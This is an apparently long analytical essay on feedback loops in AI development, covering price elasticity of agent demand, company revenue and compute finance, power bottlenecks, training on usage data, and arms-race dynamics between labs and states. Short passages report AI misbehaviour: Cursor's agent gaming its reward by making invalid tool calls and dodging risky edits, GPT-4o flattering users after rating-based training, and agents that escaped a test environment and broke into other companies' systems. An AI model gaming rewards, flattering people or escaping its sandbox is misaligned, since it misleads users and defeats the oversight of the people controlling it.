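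The elasticity can vary with price. A firm that pays someone $20 for a job has little reason to switch when an agent's price falls from $200 to $100, but a strong reason when it falls from $25 to $15. If many jobs have similar value, use can stay low through several large price cuts and then jump after a small one.

The cost of checking makes demand for agent work less sensitive to token prices. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $3 in tokens and $10 in checking, so a 10 per cent cut in token prices reduces the total cost by only about 2 per cent. If demand has an elasticity of 1.4 with respect to the total cost, its elasticity with respect to the token price is about 0.3. Agents that need less checking could therefore increase use more than cheaper tokens would.

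### What the measurements say about demand

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of roughly 0.06. At that rate, a tenfold price cut would raise use by only about 15 per cent.

This comparison probably understates the effect of price. Better models usually cost more and attract more users, which hides the customers they lose by being expensive. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to measure cause and effect, but they see some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models, which developers built into many more products as prices fell. They also expect customers to become more sensitive to price as competing models become more similar in quality.

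Demirer and colleagues kept quality constant by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. When a host's price was 1 per cent lower, its use was about 1.1 per cent higher. The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

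An elasticity of 1.1 for one host implies a smaller one for the whole market, because a host that cuts its price attracts customers from other hosts, while total use may hardly rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore take their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They leave open whether one appears over several years, since firms need time to decide where to use AI.

In December 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an elasticity of about 0.7 after comparing model versions and adjusting for capability, speed and other features. They tried to isolate the effect of price in two ways. First, they used the arrival of DeepSeek's very cheap models in January 2025 as a shock to the market. But competitors barely changed their prices, and the same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods without such a shock. Second, they used the cost of hosting models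 of similar size, which helped explain price differences between models but not changes in a given model's price.

Zhang and colleagues therefore do not treat the elasticity of 0.7 as a causal estimate. If expensive models have advantages that the data miss, the true response to price is stronger. An elasticity below 1 would also be odd for a company that sets prices to maximise profit, since it could raise its price, sell less and earn more. A large experiment that gave randomly chosen customers a lasting discount would be more informative, especially if it measured how many jobs they gave to agents instead of how many tokens they bought.

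Capability seems to influence buyers much more than price does. In the same analysis, a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplied a model's share of use by about 15. At an elasticity of 0.7, a competitor would have to cut its price roughly fiftyfold to get the same increase. Use for programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter has classified by purpose, responds particularly strongly to capability.

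Better agents can increase use even when prices do not fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and attributes much of the growth to agents. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Prices have fallen far more slowly.

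An elasticity calculated only from the growth in use and the fall in price would be misleading. Between February 2024 and October 2026, weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens, nearly 14,000-fold. At the yearly rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, the price for equal capability would have fallen about 27-fold over the same period. If price explained all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9. But use also grew because the platform attracted new customers, agents became able to do new jobs, and each job used more tokens.

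### From heavier use back to lower prices

Prices and use form a loop only if heavier use also lowers prices. A busy provider can process many customers' requests together on the same chips, which reduces the cost of each request until the hardware is full. It can also spread the cost of training a model over more customers, and its engineers learn from running the system.

Agents can also lower prices by writing faster serving code, the software that runs models for customers. Epoch AI lists several techniques that engineers already use, including speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. This work suits agents because the results are easy to check.

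The published price studies do not show how much agents have contributed to falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of cheaper chips and looked only at open-weight models, where strong competition limits profits. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense. Those improvements could have come from people, agents or both, and many might have come even if use had not grown.

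A learning curve describes the link from use to price in a simple form:

price = constant × cumulative use⁻ᵇ

Cumulative use is all the agent work customers have ever bought. If the price falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative use doubles, the learning rate is 20 per cent and b is 0.32, because 2 to the power of −0.32 is 0.8. A 1 per cent rise in cumulative use then lowers the price by 0.32 per cent. With a demand elasticity of 1.4, the lower price raises the amount of work customers buy each year by 0.32 × 1.4 = 0.45 per cent.

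The loop's strength is therefore b times the elasticity of demand, or 0.45 in this case. Yearly use is the rate at which cumulative use grows, so the loop follows the same equation as algorithmic efficiency, with its strength as the exponent, and is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The 20 per cent learning rate is an assumption, and 1.4 is higher than the elasticities from the three OpenRouter studies. Other assumptions give these loop strengths:

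| Learning rate | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 1.1 | Elasticity 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.03 |

The loop strength exceeds the threshold of 1 only when learning is very fast and demand is very responsive. As with the research loop, a weaker loop still amplifies growth from other sources. If better agents and new customers would increase use by 30 per cent a year at constant prices, a loop strength of 0.45 would raise the steady growth rate to about 55 per cent.

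Researchers cannot measure the loop's strength from past trends in price and use. If falling prices explained all of the growth in OpenRouter's use, the elasticity would be 2.9. If growth in use explained all of the fall in price, b would be about 0.35, assuming that cumulative use grew as fast as weekly use. The product of the two is 1, which is the threshold, but any pair of trends would give the same result because each number is the reciprocal of the other. Researchers would need separate evidence on each link, such as discounts unrelated to quality to measure how price affects use, and sudden changes in a provider's workload to measure how use affects price.

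The loop also depends on companies passing their savings on to customers. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, so most savings reach customers through new ones. This can happen quickly, since a version that ranks among the most capable tenth appears on OpenRouter about eleven times a year. Competition, including from open-weight models, pushes companies to offer more for the same price. If a company keeps its savings as profit, its lower costs do less to increase demand, but it has more money to spend on chips.

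## Revenue and usage data from agents in use

Agents in use earn money that their makers can spend on chips, and they produce records that can be used for training. The money involved already amounts to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, but some of it comes from investors betting on future sales, and new chips and power supplies take years to arrive. Training on those records can improve agents much sooner, though the best-documented gain for an agent is small.

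### Revenue growth sped up, then slowed

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's filing to go public. Business customers who pay by use supplied about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Much of this revenue probably comes from agent work, but the category also covers simpler jobs, such as summarising a document.

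OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. According to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's plan.

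The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that Anthropic records the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI records only its own share.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Todd thought it was too early to call this an acceleration. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Anthropic might slow down once it could no longer grow by catching up with OpenAI.

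Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 per cent in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). At their third-quarter pace, both companies' revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year, about the rate of 2025, but OpenAI's revenue stalled after that quarter.

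In August, You and Bye had suggested that the surge might be temporary. Coding agents seem to have become good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Similarly, ChatGPT lifted OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, before growth fell to threefold in 2024. A later improvement could start another surge. Anthropic's discounts and price cuts on new models also took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue growth.

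### Customers' money and investors' money

The table compares revenue with spending. Investors, or reserves that they supplied earlier, have to cover the difference.

| | Revenue | Spending | Paid for by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.5bn | $9.7bn | 46% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | about $23.5bn | about 43% |

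The 2025 row uses projections that Epoch AI cites. The OpenAI row adds the $13.5 billion quarterly operating loss that Landymore reports to the revenue implied by Huxiu. The definitions of a loss vary, so only the large differences mean much.

Anthropic's customers now pay nearly all of its current costs. Running models for them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of revenue, and the company spent several times as much on compute for research and development. Most of the compute funded by revenue from today's agents therefore goes into developing their successors.

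Future chips are harder to pay for. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $68 billion over a year, slightly less than those payments alone. Anthropic's stock market launch in November raised $81 billion, which covers the gap for now. The company is committed to these payments, but most of its customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

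Lenders financed chips before the revenue to pay for them existed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which gains from the sale, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit computing growth.

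Some of this money returns to the investors as sales. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic while also selling it computing, buying its models and competing with it. These investments and sales are therefore not good evidence of what outside customers want.

The largest cloud companies are running short of their own cash as well. Epoch AI finds that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 per cent a year, while cash from their operations has grown only 23 per cent. If these trends continue, spending will exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion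 in 2026 and a forecast of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, with almost no growth from then until 2030. Such forecasts change quickly. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts raised theirs for 2026 from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July.

Investors' expectations can also weaken the loop. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 per cent more than it forecast in January, and has cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. By 6 November, it had raised only about $11 billion. It still has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini. The day after news of OpenAI's flat revenue spread, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were down 12 per cent, though a Senate hearing about the chip maker Nvidia was also unsettling the market. One company's disappointing model can therefore make it harder for other companies to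 finance chips, even if their sales are still growing.

### Why agent capacity grew faster than computing power

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a pause between two generations of chips.

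In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. This and the October estimate can both be right, because the October figure is for the calculations that each quarter's new chips can do, while the November figure is for the agent work that all the chips sold so far could handle. The raw computing power of all those chips grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

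Limited memory explains much of this gap. While an agent works, the chip stores intermediate results from the whole job so far, so long jobs fill its memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that memory capacity can delay agents even when a chip's calculating units and its connection to memory are both partly idle.

Suppose a chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the model takes up 60, and each job needs 10. The chip can handle four jobs at once. A new chip with twice the memory and twice the speed can handle 14, because the model still takes up only 60 gigabytes. Computing power has doubled, but the number of jobs has risen 3.5-fold. (In practice, a large model is spread over many chips, but the arithmetic is similar.) Doubling the memory again would make room for 34 jobs, only 2.4 times as many, which is one reason not to expect such gains to continue. Epoch AI also expects the growth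 of agent capacity to slow.

The memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Using efficient open-weight models instead would raise this to billions.

A single company can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The leading developers probably still have less than half of all AI compute, so these two can expand their share for now, but they will reach a limit if they keep outpacing the supply.

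Competition for chips is also raising their price. Short-term rental prices have risen more than 40 per cent from their February low, Dwarkesh reports. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and blamed its operating loss mainly on this (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It earned about $2.10 per dollar of compute in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third, when it spent nearly $10 billion on compute. In this balancing loop, higher sales increase demand for chips, which raises their price, so each dollar of revenue buys less compute.

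### Power, parts and local opposition

Companies cannot avoid some delays by spending more. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

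An earlier IEA report, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their power use by 2030. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise about 120-fold in five years. To do that with only three times the power, chips would have to do about 40 times as much work per unit of electricity. If they fall short, either the IEA's projection is too low or the growth of computing power has to slow well before 2030.

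Each shortage has its own delay. High-bandwidth memory, which chip makers stack beside the processor, now accounts for 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the power bottlenecks, on a time scale that runs to six years. Agents can speed up chip design, but building a transmission line still requires land, permits and construction crews.

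More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon. Some American developers are avoiding the wait by burning gas on site. To build in parallel, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread their building programme over five sites, mostly with developers who had already secured power and permits.

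Local opposition adds to the delay. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American data centres and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025.

### Training on what users do

Usage data costs far less than a data centre, and a developer can use it within hours. For example, a customer might ask a coding agent to fix a login error. The agent changes two files, the customer undoes one change, and the program then passes its tests. The developer could train the next model to imitate the change the customer kept, reward it for making changes that customers keep, or turn the rejected change into a practice task. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher revenue can also pay for collecting data, so the money loop helps here too.

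Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its agent Composer with rewards based on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), the company describes how it collects these reactions, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial with live users, the retrained agent's changes stayed in users' code about 2 per cent more often, and users sent about 3 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

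An earlier Cursor product, Tab, improved more. Its model suggests the programmer's next edit, so it is not an agent, but it gets clear feedback within seconds. In the company's example, the model receives 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and receives nothing for making no suggestion. A suggestion therefore raises the score on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

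These results show that usage data can improve a product, but they do not establish a strong loop. That would also require the better product to attract more use, and the extra data to bring another gain of similar size. A model may learn little from ten thousand more users who ask for the same kind of repair.

Agents also give weaker signals than Tab does, because a customer may keep a change without reading it, and a fault may appear months later. Training can weaken these signals further, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward.

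OpenAI had a similar problem with its chatbot in April 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that the ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

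Privacy terms keep much of the most useful data out of training. When Anthropic asked individual users in August 2025 to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, it excluded commercial customers from the change. Business customers who pay by use supply about four fifths of its revenue, so much of the work that earns the most money may not be used directly to train the next model. Companies have good reason to insist on these terms, since an agent's records can contain their source code, contracts and customer data.

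If customers accept an agent's faulty code and the developer trains the next agent on it, that agent will make the same mistake more often. Customers also stop assigning jobs that the agent fails at, so the data contains fewer examples of its weaknesses. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated a related problem by training successive generations of language models on text from earlier ones. The later models lost rare patterns and made more errors, but the damage was much smaller when the training data still included a tenth of the original human data. Agent developers can likewise keep some human-written examples in their training data. They can also check results against tests that the agent did not write.

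## Rivals who adopt because others have

An organisation may adopt agents because a rival already has, even if both would be better off with fewer. In computer security, attackers with agents can search more software for flaws, so defenders have to find and repair those flaws sooner. Once the easy flaws are gone, attackers need better tools to find the rest. A company that uses agents to cut prices or release products earlier takes customers from companies that don't. Governments worry that a rival state's agents will give it a military or economic advantage.

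These reactions form a reinforcing loop only if each side's adoption leads the other to adopt more. If better defence made attacks so unprofitable that criminals gave up, for instance, the loop would be balancing.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Before the Second World War, the British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x and y be the number of agents that two rivals use:

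yearly change in x = k·y − a·x + g

yearly change in y = l·x − b·y + h

The numbers k and l measure each side's response to its rival's stock. The numbers a and b measure restraint, which is how strongly a side's own costs hold it back as its stock grows. The constants g and h cover every reason for adding agents that has nothing to do with the rival. The two stocks settle at a stable level if restraint outweighs response:

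a × b > k × l

Suppose that both sides have a response of 0.5 and a restraint of 0.6, and that each would add 6 agents a year for its own reasons. Without a rival, a side stops growing at 10 agents, because restraint (0.6 × 10) then cancels the 6. With a rival, each side still stops growing, but at 60 agents, six times as many. The rival's stock then adds 0.5 × 60 = 30 agents a year, which together with the 6 equals the restraint of 0.6 × 60 = 36.

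The multiplication happens because each side keeps reacting to the other. Each extra agent on one side eventually leads the other side to add 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 agents, and those lead the first side to add 0.69 more. This 0.69 is the loop's strength, and Richardson's stability condition amounts to keeping it below 1.

If the same rivals respond slightly more strongly to each other, their stocks grow without limit. The table shows each side's stock over time, starting at 10, with restraint fixed at 0.6.

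| After | Response 0.5 | Response 0.6 | Response 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 5 years | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 years | 42 | 70 | 130 |
| 20 years | 53 | 130 | 457 |
| Final level | 60 | none | none |

The three cases look almost the same after a year, so a burst of adoption soon after a rival's move is weak evidence of a runaway. Weaker restraint can also cause a runaway. If agents became cheaper and restraint fell from 0.6 to 0.4, even a response of 0.5 would be enough to start one.

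The race is stable when the product of the two sides' responses is less than the product of their restraints, so a side that responds weakly can offset one that responds strongly. With responses of 0.9 and 0.3 and a restraint of 0.6 on each side, the two sides settle at 100 and 60 agents.

Even in the runaway case, with a response of 0.7, the growth rate falls towards 10 per cent a year and stays there, so this is not self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used for AI research. The equations also describe how many agents rivals use, and that number can grow without the agents improving.

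### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let outsiders run their own code on a web server without logging in. Both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI stressed that AI had found them before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

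Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Owners around the world rushed to update their servers. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked.

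Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after their release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass break-ins. The two accounts are compatible if most of the early activity consisted of searches for vulnerable servers and failed attempts.

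Later reports described more serious attacks. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI assistance to take full control of 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports targets in four countries.

Both sides therefore used AI, but it is less clear that either did so because the other had. Website owners mostly reacted by installing fixes or restricting access, neither of which requires an agent. Defenders seem to have been less able to repair flaws than to find them, and agents that find flaws faster help defenders only if someone can also repair them faster. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. In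 *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) reports that the project had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained because an October fix was incomplete.

By December, Irei was asking whether the security field had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, since the rush to install fixes may have prevented more.

### More flaws found, but few more exploited

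METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of public discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms before and after January 2026. The pace changed most in security. The table shows newly disclosed flaws in cURL (a data transfer tool), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet connections), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products.

| | All of 2025 | 2026, to the date shown | Credited to AI, 2026 |
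|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

Only a low share of the Firefox and Microsoft flaws is credited to AI, so other causes are possible, though finders may also use AI without mentioning it. Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

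Attacks have grown much more slowly. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 45 per cent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Defenders may be staying ahead, but attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the gap could still close.

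METR found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, though the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. By August, AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

Seven long-running measures of algorithms, by contrast, showed no clear acceleration. One was the speed of training a small image classifier. An AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, which is not unusual by historical standards. Another was the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has kept improving at about its old pace. METR warns that AI companies may be making algorithmic discoveries without publishing them, so this result is weak evidence about progress inside the companies.

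Rivalry could help explain why security stands out. METR suggests that people may be spending far more on searching for flaws, with or without AI, and that some do so "through fear". This would be the response in Richardson's equations, but METR offers it as one of several possible explanations. Language models may also be better at finding flaws than at improving algorithms, and security has unusually good public records.

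Counts of flaws do not show how many defenders use agents, or why. The clearest examples come from companies that make AI. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws. Its own models also did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One aim was to protect its model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Surveying ordinary companies about why they bought security agents, and what they would have bought otherwise, would be a better test.

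### Do AI companies rush because of each other?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter claiming that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories know these companies from the inside, which gives their claim some weight. But the claim is general, and it does not identify any product released early or safety test cut short because of a rival.

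The best-documented recent schedule changes are delays. OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed pretraining to allow more time to improve security and alignment, not because of an incident.

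Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. This is a plausible inference, though Amodei also describes the shorter wait as a first step that Anthropic may extend.

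Amodei acknowledges that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Companies may copy one another's safeguards as well as their speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, although leading also speeds up the whole field.

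In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the mechanism appealing but notes that applicants might name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks that Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that a race to meet them would therefore not make up for a faster race towards superintelligence.

Anthropic's delay offers a chance to measure how companies respond to each other. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had fixed their schedules before 30 November, when Anthropic announced the delay, an auditor could check whether they then sped up, slowed down or changed nothing. Public release dates would be a poor substitute because they leave out internal use.

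### The race between states

Fear of China is the most common reason given in the United States for not slowing down. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would cut that lead by about an eighth to a quarter.

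No one knows how Chinese developers would react if American developers slowed down. They might use the time to catch up, or they might slow down too if much of their progress depends on following American models. The two countries dispute how much Chinese companies gain from distilling them.

States can also try to make it harder for a rival to build AI. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while it negotiates on safety. In Richardson's equations, such controls increase the rival's restraint, but they may also add a grievance that gives it a stronger reason of its own to build. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

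### Proposals to slow down together

The signatories of the July letter ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder points out that they want the ability to slow development if necessary, but do not call for a stop or a pause.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

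In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before its release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block their training or release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
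- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Nobody could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period sets a minimum time for each cycle of the research loop. If a new model takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 33 to 49 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. But the same wait lengthens the cycle proportionally more as AI speeds up development. If agents cut development to one month, a 60-day wait could triple the length of the cycle, and a company could complete no more than about six cycles a year however capable its agents became.

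David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators but small ones cannot. He adds that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

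Limiting the law to the frontier answers much of the second point, but not the first. A start-up with an ordinary product would be exempt, while one trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A uniform slowdown would also tend to keep companies in their current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. But Anthropic's delay gives rivals time to catch up, which is hard to explain if its only aim is to protect its lead.

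### When an agreement changes the equations

In the example where both rivals settle at 60 agents, suppose they agree to cut to 30 each. If nothing else changes, they regain half of the cut in seven years and eventually return to 60. In the runaway case, with a response of 0.7, a cut from 130 to 55 delays the buildup by only five years. A one-off pause also only delays the race, unless people use the time to change the conditions that drive it.

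A lasting agreement has to change the coefficients. If inspections led each side to respond to what its rival was doing instead of what it feared, the response coefficient might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and both would settle at 20 agents instead of 60. Fines, licences or mandatory tests could have the same effect by raising the restraint coefficient from 0.6 to 0.8.

In Richardson's equations, one side can lower both sides' totals by acting alone. If one rival doubles its restraint to 1.2 and the other's stays the same, the first settles at about 14 agents and the second at about 22. The second also cuts back because it has fewer rival agents to respond to.

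The July letter's signatories do not expect this to happen between AI companies, and Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so a company that saw others slow down would take the chance to get ahead. Promises and inspections would not be enough without penalties for breaking the agreement.

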